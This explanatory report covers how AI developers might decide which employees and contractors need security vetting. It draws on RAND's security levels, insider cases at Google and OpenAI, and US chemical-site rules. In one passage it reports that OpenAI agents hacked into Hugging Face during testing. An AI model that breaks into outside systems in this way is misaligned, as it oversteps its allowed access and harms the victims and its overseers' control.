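# Deciding which staff at AI developers must be security-vetted

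## What a vetted population is and why AI developers need to define one

A company that develops advanced AI may have thousands of employees and contractors. It has to decide which of them need more than an ordinary hiring check, which confirms a person's name, right to work and last job. The people it requires to pass security vetting are its vetted population. Security vetting means checking a person's identity, record, ties and conduct to decide whether to trust them with sensitive access.

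An AI developer needs to vet some staff in depth but not all, and to have a reason for where it draws the line. Vetting everybody would be expensive and slow, intrude on privacy and lose recruits. The US government's clearance process is the obvious model, but in the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on AI security, called it too slow for AI companies, which also employ a very high proportion of technical staff who are not US citizens. Vetting nobody would leave the company relying on hiring managers' impressions while it is growing fast. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, the leading AI companies have quickly added thousands of employees, staff often move between companies, and OpenAI has warned its staff in training sessions that outsiders may offer them money, listen to them in cafes or try to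 seduce them.

### Assets, insiders and access

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. According to a RAND report on protecting weights from theft (2024), training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Thiergart pointed out that a thief could also remove the safety training the developer added before release.

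Weights are therefore the standard example of a critical asset, which is anything whose theft, loss, damage or misuse would cause serious harm. The cryptographic keys that protect the weights are critical assets too. Research know-how may also be one, and it is much harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, whereas the techniques behind a model exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and can leak in a conversation. This greatly affects the size of the vetted population, because a company may be able to cut the number of people who can read its weights to a few dozen, but it can hardly do the same for people who know something worth stealing, who may include most of its research staff.

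An insider is anyone to whom the organisation has given access to its premises, systems or information, including contractors and cleaners with badges. The ways to steal model weights that RAND catalogued include bribing insiders, extorting them and getting a spy hired. The experts RAND interviewed gave very different estimates of how feasible these methods are, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that developers should put significant effort into reducing it.

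Direct access is a person's permission to read, copy or change an asset. Indirect access is the ability to gain or cause access through another account, system, piece of code or place the person controls. A researcher with permission to open the weight files has direct access. An administrator who can reset that researcher's password has indirect access, and so does an engineer who can change the software that loads the files.

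OpenAI's code shows how an employee's access to know-how can differ from their access to model weights. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites former employees and others who said the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anybody with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights and that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories under strict controls. By that account, an engineer with ordinary code access had direct access to a lot of know-how but not to the weights. Whether the engineer had indirect access to the weights would depend on whether a change to the shared code could end up running on the machines that hold them, and on who had to approve the change.

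A vetting list based only on a table of permissions will omit people with indirect access, and there can be many of them. Suppose that 30 people have permission to read a model's weights and 90 more could reach the weights through an administrator's account or a change to the code. If the developer vets everyone on its permissions list and all 30 pass, its coverage (the share of people able to reach the asset who have passed vetting) is 30 out of 120, or 25 per cent.

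Staff can also gain access through the spaces they are allowed to enter. A restricted area is a physical or computing space that only approved people may enter without an escort, such as a server hall or a network cut off from the rest of the company. Unescorted access is permission to enter or use such a space without an approved person watching. A technician who comes once a year to repair the cooling can work under escort, so the company need not vet them. But escorting takes up the time of someone who has other work, and an escort who does not understand the technician's work may not notice them plugging in the wrong device. Restricting access to approved people also works only if the company can keep everyone else out. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reported that an OpenAI engineer, whom the FBI arrested in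 October 2026, allegedly hid a recorder in a conference room that he had no authority to enter. He has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

### Scope, depth and outcome

A company that says "we vet our staff" could be referring to whom it vets (scope), how deeply it checks them (depth), or what it does when a check turns up something bad (outcome). People often confuse these questions, and a good answer to one can lead them to overlook a poor answer to another.

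The US government's system keeps them apart fairly clearly. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants to federal jobs, describe how it works:

- Scope follows from the job. A person cannot start the process on their own initiative. An agency or an approved contractor starts it because the position requires vetting, and may start it again when the person moves to another position.
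- Depth follows from the level of trust that the position requires. There are up to six steps, from a conditional job offer through a questionnaire, first database checks, a background investigation and a decision to continuing checks afterwards. Some applicants fill in a questionnaire and little more. Others give fingerprints and sit through interviews, and the investigator talks to people who know them.
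- Outcome is a judgement by a trained official, who weighs the file against written standards. Agencies differ in the risks they will accept, so the same fact can lead to approval at one and refusal at another. A refusal may cost the applicant the job, and there may be a right of appeal.

Suppose a developer puts 20 senior researchers through long interviews but runs no checks on the contractors who administer its servers. Its vetting is deep but poorly scoped. Improving the interviews won't address the risk from the contractors, because they are never interviewed. Choosing the vetted population is a question of scope, and the other two questions affect it only where they change who has access to what.

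Walsh and colleagues note that some agencies let people start work, or hold an interim clearance, while the full investigation is still under way. A developer that does the same will have people near its assets whose checks are incomplete, and it should not count them as vetted when it works out coverage.

Passing the check should not by itself give anyone access, either. In the federal system, an eligible person still gets no access until the agency grants the clearance and the person has a confirmed need to know the particular information. If an AI developer treats vetting as general permission, its vetting programme will increase the number of people who can reach its weights.

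### Two basic definitions

An asset-based definition requires vetting for people who can reach listed critical assets. A hospital pharmacy uses this approach if it runs extra checks only on staff who hold keys to the controlled-drugs cupboard. Vetting the right people depends on listing the right assets and correctly identifying who can reach them.

A facility-wide definition treats a whole site as restricted and requires vetting for everyone who may enter it unescorted. At an airport, for example, someone who sells coffee beyond the staff gate needs a security pass, just as an aircraft mechanic does. This approach avoids having to work out what each person could reach, but it means vetting many people who could do little harm. It also doesn't address remote access, such as an engineer logging in from home.

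The two can also stand side by side, as they did in the US rules for high-risk chemical sites.

### RAND's five security levels

How widely a developer should vet its staff depends partly on which attackers it wants to keep out. The usual terms for this come from the 2024 RAND report, which defined five security levels by the strength of the attacker a system should be able to resist.

| Level | Attacker to resist | Typical examples |
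|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | Individual professional hackers, capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal hacking groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
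| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few targets that the strongest states care about most |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for vetting. RAND left insiders out of the attackers that SL2 must resist, though it warned that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds insiders to those attackers, and it also adds an insider threat programme and an effort to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights. Thiergart estimated in May 2025, from her own contacts with the companies, that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. If she was right, many of them were only then beginning to build defences against their own staff.

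RAND explicitly left open which level a developer should aim for. Its experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Part of this disagreement is about productivity, and software can ease it by letting researchers work with a model through an interface that makes copying difficult, so that fewer of them need direct access to the weight files.

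*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafted requirements for the scheme's top level, which RAND had judged unattainable in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to research know-how and allowed that a company might reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how. Such a company would need strong insider defences around the people who can access the weights. It could leave most other researchers with ordinary checks if it accepted that an insider might steal its methods.

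### What vetting can and cannot do

Vetting examines a person's history and present ties. It can expose a false identity, an invented career, a relevant criminal record, or an undisclosed connection to a foreign government. It is therefore most useful against spies who apply for jobs. It also helps, though less, with applicants whose debts make them easy to bribe.

Vetting does not stop someone who becomes a risk later. An employee may pass every check honestly and then, three years on, run out of money, fall out with a manager or receive a threat against relatives abroad. The US government used to address this by repeating the investigation every five to ten years for certain positions. It now uses continuous vetting, which Walsh and colleagues describe as automated checks of databases covering areas such as criminal activity, credit, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity, together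 with a duty on staff to report changes and worrying behaviour. This shortens the delay before an event is discovered, but it can still miss anything that leaves no record, such as a grudge, unless somebody reports it. Private employers are in a weaker position still, and Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting "inherently limited".

Some losses have nothing to do with bad character. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that employees who accidentally reveal sensitive information in casual conversation or a conference talk are a major risk, and a clean record does not prevent such slips. Outsiders can also use an insider's access. According to NDTV, the security firm Hacktron AI told reporters that three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and gained access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository. Even the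 strictest vetting of those employees would not have prevented the break-in.

For these reasons vetting makes sense only as one defence among several. RAND called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, along with supervised physical access at SL5 for everyone, including approved staff. The other layers also affect who needs vetting. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights limits what one bad insider can do, and a more restrictive interface reduces the number of people who must be vetted.

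To define a vetted population, a developer first lists its assets and traces everyone who can reach them, directly or indirectly. It then chooses whether to set the boundary around those assets or around whole sites, and sorts people into tiers, which are levels of vetting matched to the harm their access could do. Data centres, administrators and contractors need separate attention because their access is easy to overlook. The developer must next check the list against the law on nationality, export controls and employment, and estimate its burden and coverage, if possible against an alternative. After that, it must keep the list correct as people change jobs and engineers change systems.

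## Listing what needs protection and who can reach it

Before a developer can decide whom to vet, it needs a written list of its critical assets. Each entry should name a particular thing in a particular place. "Source code" is too vague, since it covers both the code for the company's careers page and the software that runs on the machines holding its model weights. "The weights of the model now in training, with all saved copies and backups" is precise enough for someone to find out who can open the files.

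Some assets do more harm when someone alters or misuses them than when someone steals them, and the people who can alter an asset are often different from the people who can read it. It helps to list the kind of harm next to each asset.

### Candidate assets

| Candidate | Main harm | Does it belong on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Theft | Yes, unless the company has published them |
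| Encryption keys | Theft or loss | Yes, if they unlock anything else on the list |
| Source code | Theft or harmful changes | Code that contains secret methods, and code that runs where the weights are |
| Research insights | Theft | The few that would help a rival most |
| Unreleased models in use | Misuse | Yes, if the model could do serious damage |
| Safeguard settings | Harmful changes | Yes, for people who can change them |
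| Hardware | Theft, damage or tampering | Machines that hold weights or keys, and confidential designs |
| Confidential meetings | Eavesdropping | Rooms and calls where leaders regularly discuss other entries |
| Customer data | Theft | Yes, though its guardians may be a different group of staff |

Encryption keys need their own entry because a thief who copies encrypted weights also needs the key to read them, and different people usually manage the two. A developer that lists only the weights may overlook the people who manage the keys. Keys also need protection against loss, because a company that loses the only copy of a key can no longer read its own weights.

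Staff who test an unreleased model through an internal interface cannot copy its weights, but they can use it. NDTV carried a November 2026 Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face that summer while OpenAI was testing them. Because a model can cause harm this way without being stolen, a developer has reason to list access to powerful models separately from access to their weights, particularly where testers use versions without the usual restrictions.

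Safeguard settings are the filters that block dangerous requests and the monitoring that flags suspicious use. Someone who reads them may learn how to avoid them, but someone who can switch them off for a chosen account can do much more damage, because that account's user then gets a more dangerous product than the public does. The developer should vet the people who can change the settings, and often doesn't need to vet those who can only read them.

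Meetings are the most unusual item in the table because a conversation has no file or list of permissions. A developer cannot list every conversation, but it can list the rooms where its leaders discuss unreleased models or negotiate with governments, and treat each room much as it would a server.

Customer data also needs protection, but it is easy to overlook when the focus is on model weights. Mint cites the case of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a jury convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he took hundreds of thousands of dollars for private information about users who criticised the kingdom, and a court sentenced him to 42 months in prison. AI developers hold their users' conversations with chatbots, which could be just as useful to a government looking for its critics.

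Every asset on the list adds people to the vetted population, so the developer should also record what it left off and why. Published papers and weights that anyone can download don't belong on the list, and ordinary business records usually don't either. A reviewer can challenge a recorded omission but may not notice an asset that nobody considered.

### Why know-how is harder to fence than weights

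The entry for research insights is the hardest to write. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may be a way to train a model better (by cleaning the data more effectively, for example), improve it after training, or run it more cheaply. The definition excludes model weights, raw data and anything already public.

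These insights are valuable. The same report cites evidence that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that average rate, a rival one year behind on methods would need about 2.8 times as much computing power (2^(12/8)) to train an equally good model.

A thief who takes weights gets one working model and can use it at once. Using a stolen training method requires chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has them can apply the method to every model they train later. Which loss is worse depends on the thief, since a criminal group would probably rather have the weights, while a well-funded competitor might prefer the method.

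Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe several properties that make an insight easier or harder to protect, and each bears on how many people the developer would have to vet:

- Size. Someone can memorise an idea that fits in a few sentences, so restricting the document it appears in does little good. Everyone who has heard the idea counts as having access. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to carry away.
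- Access. A small team can keep some secrets to itself, but many techniques are useless until engineers across the company apply them.
- Medium. The developer has to trace who can reach the code, who can open the documents and who remembers the method separately, and will find different people each time.
- Observability. If outsiders can work out a technique by studying the product, vetting staff to protect it is largely wasted effort.
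- Shelf life. Some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years. There is little point in starting a long investigation of someone to protect a method that rivals will find next month.

A developer's most valuable ideas may be short enough to steal easily. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough that a person could reveal it in an overheard phone call.

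The report drew on 20 experts, who rated each kind of attack as feasible or not, so its ranking of threats is a matter of judgement. Its point about where know-how sits has better support, because outsiders have already looked for it in staff chat. According to NDTV, a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, that were open to the whole company, which means every employee could read whatever the hacker read. In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic described the data as including some business contact information and basic user account records.

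The main remedy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that fewer places hold it and fewer people know all of it. Someone drawing up a vetting list can then replace the unmanageable entry "our research" with several projects, each with a name and a list of members. But compartmentalisation can slow research, because researchers often make progress by hearing about work that isn't theirs. According to the report, this conflict between security and research is likely to be sharper for insights than for weights, because guarding conversations disrupts more of the working day than guarding a server.

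### Tracing who can reach an asset

With the list written, the developer takes each asset in turn and traces the people who can reach it:

1. Write down everyone who has direct access to the asset.
2. Add everyone who controls an account, system, code path or room through which it is possible to reach the asset or somebody already on the list. (A code path is software whose changes end up running where the asset is.)
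3. Repeat step 2 with the new names, and stop when a round adds nobody.

Let S₀ be the set of people with direct access, and let C(S) be the set of people who control a route to the asset or to anyone in S. Each round computes Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ C(Sₖ), and the trace ends when Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ. The trace always ends because every round but the last adds at least one person and the company has finitely many people.

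Suppose a company has six people and wants to know who can reach the weights of an unreleased model.

| Person | What the person can do | Enters |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Open the weight files | At the start |
| Cluster administrator | Manage the machines that store the files | Round 1 |
| Identity administrator | Manage staff logins, including the researcher's | Round 1 |
| Engineer | Change the code that launches jobs on those machines | Round 1 |
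| Data-centre technician | Work unescorted in the room that houses the login servers | Round 2 |
| Recruiter | Use email and the database of job applicants | Never |

The trace starts with the researcher, the only person with permission to open the files. Round 1 adds the cluster administrator, who controls the machines the files are on; the identity administrator, who controls the account that opens them; and the engineer, who controls software that runs beside them. Round 2 adds the technician, who may never have entered the hall where the weights are, because the identity administrator's work depends on the login servers, which the technician can reach. Round 3 adds nobody, so the trace ends with five of the six people. If the company had vetted only the researcher, its coverage would be one of the five, or 20 per cent.

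The recruiter stays off the list because of how this company's systems work, not because of the job title. At a company where the recruitment software automatically creates accounts for new starters and sets their permissions by job, a recruiter who can edit those records could give someone access to the weights, so the trace would put the recruiter on the list. A developer therefore can't rely on another company's list of sensitive jobs.

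The method can also list too many people. If a manager's pressure on a researcher or a friend's request for a favour counts as control, the list will soon include the whole company. A workable rule is to count only what a person can do alone, with the access their job gives them. Where the company requires a second person to approve a change, access to make that change may not count, provided that the second person really examines it.

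The round in which someone enters does not measure how dangerous their access is. An identity administrator who enters in round 1 may be able to reach every asset the company has, while the researcher at the start can reach only one. Recording the route by which each person entered is useful because engineers may be able to close it, which can be cheaper than vetting everyone who uses it.

An access trace that relies on a system's original design records will miss any routes that staff have added since. NDTV reported that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools, such as the isolated environments in which researchers stress-test new models, and that the company did not always check the changes for security problems. OpenAI said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The people tracing access need to test what accounts and badges can actually open, and to ask the engineers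 who maintain the systems.

The people with direct access to a research method are those who work on the project, belong to its chat channel or have permission to read its code and documents. For a meeting, the list starts with those who attend. The next round adds anyone who can enter the room when it is empty, including cleaners and the staff who maintain its screens.

### Testing the list against three cases

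Three cases involving engineers at AI companies show how important the asset list is. A jury has convicted the engineer in the first case, while the other two rest on allegations.

Google hired Linwei Ding, a software engineer, in 2019. According to EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal*, which reproduces the Justice Department's announcement, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files from Google's network to a personal account between about May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the design of Google's AI chips and of the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. Silicon Valley Daily's *Google Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024) reports that the first indictment called part of this software the "brain" of Google's supercomputing data centres because it assigns work to the machines.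 The later indictment charged him with seven counts of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15 years in prison, and seven counts of theft of trade secrets, each carrying up to 10 years. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

None of the trade secrets in the charges were model weights. A developer that listed only weights and keys would have counted Ding among the staff to vet only if he could change, not just read about, the software that runs jobs on the machines. If the developer had also listed hardware designs and data-centre software, it would have counted him regardless of his access to the weights.

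Vetting him when he joined Google in 2019 would probably have found nothing relevant, since the conduct in the indictment began three years later. Rescreening might have worked better. Around June 2022 he was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by May 2023 he had founded and was running his own. He hid both from Google, so a questionnaire alone might not have revealed them. But a company usually leaves records such as registration papers and investor presentations, which an investigator searching for his outside business interests in 2023 could have found.

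Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineering lead at OpenAI, of hiding a recorder in a conference room. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* gives the dates in the criminal complaint. Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026, about two days after he allegedly installed it, and a camera filmed him in the room on 5 October. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

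Prosecutors say he was trying to record conversations. OpenAI's leaders used the room to discuss research, product plans and business deals, and to brief government officials. The company said after the arrest that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors later alleged a larger loss than the complaint had described. In a court filing of 23 November, reported in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, they said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, many of them touching on possible trade secrets.

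Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and deny that he was stealing secrets for it. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. But at the bail hearing a few days later, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge said there was "no spy story" before him at that point and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. According to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, the government has since asked for his return to custody, citing his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence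 plans to ask for a delay.

If OpenAI's asset list had left out meetings, the company would have had no reason to ask who could enter the room that was allegedly bugged. Even if the list had included the room, the result would have depended on how OpenAI traced access to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, only executives and their assistants could book the room. Tracing access through the booking rules would therefore have missed the accused man, while checking who could physically enter should have identified him, since a camera filmed him inside.

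It is harder to judge whether vetting could have found anything in Alfozan's case than in Ding's. According to the Los Angeles Times, a venture capital firm in Riyadh publicly lists him as a venture partner, and he said in a recent podcast that he hoped to go back to Saudi Arabia eventually. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a court memo in which prosecutors said he exchanged frequent messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative there. A background check wouldn't include private messages, so the company would have had to learn of the approaches from Alfozan himself.

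Those facts would have justified asking him about outside interests and job offers, but hardly refusing him a job, because many honest engineers advise investors in their home country and think about moving back. One of his lawyers has urged people not to draw conclusions from his nationality, and doing so would also raise legal questions for any employer.

In the last case, Mint reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued an engineer who went to OpenAI, alleging that he took confidential files to his new job. Litigation between OpenAI and Apple involves a similar claim about departing employees. The lawsuit alone does not prove xAI's claim. If the claim is true, the engineer needed only ordinary access to files and a new employer, not a foreign sponsor or a false identity. Vetting on his first day at xAI could not have detected a job offer that came later. Warning signs, such as his notice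 or unusual copying, would have been more likely to appear in his last weeks there.

| Person | List of weights and keys only | List that adds code, designs, know-how and meetings | Facility-wide definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Only if he could change the software running on the machines | Yes | Yes, if it covers engineering offices as well as data centres |
| Alfozan | Only if his engineering work gave him a route to them | Yes, if the trace follows who can open the door | Yes, if it covers the office |
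| Former xAI engineer | Depends on his permissions | Probably, if the files were technical | Yes, if he worked on site |

A facility-wide definition does well in the table because it covers employees whatever they work on, and all three people were employees. But vetting someone does little good if it happens years before the warning signs appear, and in at least two of the three cases they appeared, or would have appeared, mainly after hiring. The three cases are also a poor sample because only cases that became public are included, which omits anyone whom vetting kept out and anyone who hasn't been caught.

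### Shared code and internal search tools

Prosecutors say Alfozan's preparations included repeatedly asking Codex, a productivity tool OpenAI provides for its own staff, about the company's meetings with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. They say he also looked for information about a visit by ministry officials on 9 September, and afterwards for any internal context, such as Slack messages. This account comes from Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting.

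An internal AI search tool is a language model connected to a company's documents, chat, calendars or code. When an employee types a question in ordinary words, the tool searches those sources and writes an answer from the relevant passages. If the tool is limited by the employee's own permissions, it returns only what they could already open, but it makes that material easier to find. Without it, they would have to know that a document existed, guess where it was and understand the project's jargon. The tool can also combine a calendar entry, a chat message and a draft agenda into an answer that none of them contains on its own.

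The problem is more serious if the tool has wider permissions than the person using it, because everyone who can query the tool then has indirect access to whatever it can read and repeat. In the tracing method, the tool counts as a system through which people can reach an asset, so a trace should include its users as well as its administrators.

According to a Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026, OpenAI's shared code repository was dense and complicated, and its size may have put off some would-be attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. The report relied on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who also said that the company had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a code-storage service, where a determined person could find crucial information.

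OpenAI disputes that it ignored the problem, saying that it invests heavily in security and has restricted access to sensitive work. One of the five sources agreed about the restrictions. The sources are anonymous and describe practices over several years, so their account is better evidence of how OpenAI used to work than of who can read what today. Reuters also reported that an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, which suggests that OpenAI thought much still needed fixing.

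Search tools can also help the company by recording who asked what. Prosecutors quote Alfozan's alleged questions in their filings. A developer that reviews these records may notice an engineer asking about executives' meetings long before an ordinary background check would find anything. But it has to decide in advance which questions deserve attention, because most people who look up a meeting room have an innocent reason.

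When most of a developer's technical staff can search its code and chat, the first step of tracing who can reach its know-how may already include most of them. The developer can vet them all, or it can first restrict access to the code, channels and search tool and then repeat the trace. Restricting access first takes longer to organise and will annoy researchers, but it leaves fewer people to vet and fewer who could leak the know-how.

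## Drawing the boundary around assets or around whole sites

Once a developer has listed its assets and traced who can reach them, it has to define who needs vetting. It can use an asset-based definition, which covers the people who can reach listed assets and depends on the list being correct, or a facility-wide definition, which covers everyone who may enter a site unescorted and depends on the entrances being well guarded.

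The US government had to turn these ideas into a working rule for thousands of chemical sites, most of them privately owned. Because US agencies must publish estimates of the paperwork they ask businesses to do, there are unusually detailed public records of how the number of people to vet changes with the boundary.

### The rule for chemical sites

A 2006 law gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) power to regulate security at high-risk chemical sites. In April 2007, DHS issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a set of 18 performance standards. Each site had to write a security plan showing how it would meet the standards that applied to it, and DHS had to approve the plan.

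The twelfth standard, RBPS 12, required background checks on people with access to "restricted areas or critical assets", so it covered access to places as well as things. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that later ran the programme, defines a critical asset on its web page *CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standard (RBPS) 12* by the harm that its theft, loss, damage or disruption would cause to human life, national security or the economy. The page's examples include storage tanks and pipes, but also emergency procedures, trained security staff and the computer systems that control chemical processes.

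DHS called the people who needed checks "affected individuals". DHS (2013) divided them into two groups:

- Site personnel with access to a restricted area or critical asset. They needed the checks even if someone escorted them.
- Visitors with unescorted access to a restricted area or critical asset. A visitor under escort did not need the checks.

The rule exempted federal officials and state and local police on official duty, as well as state and local emergency responders during an emergency. If a site expected to need other unchecked people in a crisis, such as a specialist repair crew, it could describe the situation in its plan, and DHS would decide whether its precautions were good enough.

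DHS's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Personnel Surety Program* (2015) let each site class contractors as personnel or as visitors, according to its security, operations and business practices. A welder could therefore work unchecked under escort if the site classed them as a visitor, but not if it classed them as personnel for the same job.

Each affected individual had to go through four checks. CISA suggests how a site might carry them out:

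1. Identity: confirm that the person's name matches their social security number.
2. Criminal history: search federal, state and county records wherever the person has lived or worked in the past seven years.
3. Right to work: complete the standard federal employment form or use the government's online verification service.
4. Terrorist ties: have the government compare the person's details with its terrorist watchlist.

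A site could arrange the first three checks itself. Private companies cannot see the watchlist, so for the fourth check the site sent the person's name, date of birth and a few other details to DHS. It could also rely on certain federal credentials whose holders the government had already screened, such as the card that port workers carry. The watchlist checks took much longer to set up than the others. DHS withdrew one proposal in 2012 after industry objections and did not start the checks until December 2015, at the highest-risk sites. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards; Personnel Surety Program Implementation Notice* (2019) extended them to the remaining sites.

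### How much freedom a site had

CFATS did not specify which parts of a site had to be restricted areas. DHS told sites in 2013 that they had "wide latitude" to define their restricted areas and critical assets, and pointed out that this could reduce the number of people they had to check. Sites could also let fewer people in, or escort visitors instead of checking them. A site could propose video monitoring in place of an in-person escort. The 2015 and 2019 notices repeated these options, and CISA described them as a way for each site to balance who needed checking against its security problems, costs and burden.

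Suppose a chemical wholesaler has 100 employees and keeps its one dangerous product in a locked cage. RBPS 12 allowed the wholesaler to propose either of two boundaries. It could restrict only the cage, vet the 15 people with keys and escort anyone else who needed to go in, which works much like an asset-based definition. Or it could use a facility-wide definition, restricting the whole warehouse and vetting all 100 employees.

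### What DHS assumed about the boundary

To estimate the paperwork, DHS needed to know how many people worked at each category of site and what share of them had access to a restricted area or critical asset. It sorted the sites into four tiers by risk, with tier 1 the highest. (These tiers are not levels of vetting.) It then divided each tier into four kinds of site, giving 16 categories.

DHS's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Personnel Surety Program* (2014) presents two sets of figures for visitors and for the share of staff with access: the department's own and those supplied by the American Chemistry Council, a trade association.

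| Kind of site | Main danger | Visitors a year | Staff with access, according to the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open plant with 100 or more employees | Release of a chemical | 1,200 | 80% |
| Open plant with fewer than 100 employees | Release of a chemical | 300 | 80% |
| Enclosed plant or warehouse | Release of a chemical | 300 | 80% |
| Theft or diversion site | Someone steals a chemical or buys it under a false identity | 50 | 15% |

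The gap between 80 and 15 per cent is probably due to the different dangers at the two kinds of site. At a plant where a damaged pipe could release toxic gas, the things that need protection are spread across the site, and most employees work near them. Where the danger is theft of a particular product, the company can keep that product in one place. A narrow boundary therefore excludes only a fifth of the staff at the first kind of site but 85 per cent at the second.

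DHS compared three ways of counting everyone at all four tiers. Two used the Council's shares, and the third assumed that every employee and resident contractor had access, as they would if each site restricted its whole area. All three used the Council's visitor numbers and treated every visitor as unescorted, though DHS did not expect sites to let many in without an escort.

| Source of staff numbers | Share of staff with access | First-year total, 2013 notice | First-year total, 2014 notice |
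|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, adjusted with industry figures | 80% or 15% | 972,584 | 995,944 |
| Sites' own reports | 80% or 15% | 896,286 | 919,646 |
| Sites' own reports | 100% | 1,806,996 | 1,830,356 |

The second and third rows differ only in the share of staff with access, which doubles the total. The totals rose slightly between 2013 and 2014 because DHS raised its estimate of yearly turnover among frequent visitors from 71 to 81.75 per cent. DHS did so after accepting the American Trucking Associations' argument that delivery drivers change jobs more often than it had assumed.

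DHS chose the highest of the three estimates. It said this estimate reflected the sites it regulated, used the staff numbers those sites had reported and counted visitors separately. But the estimate in the second row also does all of this, so these are not reasons to reject the Council's shares. The 100 per cent figure is best read as a cautious budgeting assumption, not as evidence that operators drew their boundaries around whole sites.

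The staff numbers mattered almost as much as the boundary. DHS's 2007 model assumed 47 people at a typical tier 1 theft site, including a year's replacements, while the sites' own reports implied 783. DHS overestimated the number at large open plants in the same tier, assuming 3,050 people based on a survey by the refiners' association, when the reports implied 719. An AI developer should be able to avoid errors this large by counting people from its payroll, badge and account records.

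The totals also count submissions, not distinct people. A contractor who worked at three sites might appear three times, because each site or its agent could submit their details. DHS deliberately allowed for this after learning that background-check firms routinely resubmit people when they change jobs or contracts.

### Recalculating the estimate

DHS planned to begin with tiers 1 and 2 only, so its official burden figures cover just those sites.

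| | 2013 notice | 2014 notice |
|---|---|---|
| People a year, averaged over three years | 191,845 | 195,049 |
| Hours a year | 104,076 | 113,573 |
| Labour cost | $4,371,181 | $4,770,051 |
| Card readers | $399,813 | $399,813 |
| Published total | $4,770,994 | $4,844,008 |

The last column contains a mistake. Labour and card readers add up to $5,169,864, about $326,000 more than the total DHS published. The same notice says DHS multiplied its count of 3,566 sites by 1.22 to reach 4,000. The correct factor is 1.12, which the tables use, so this second error is only in the text.

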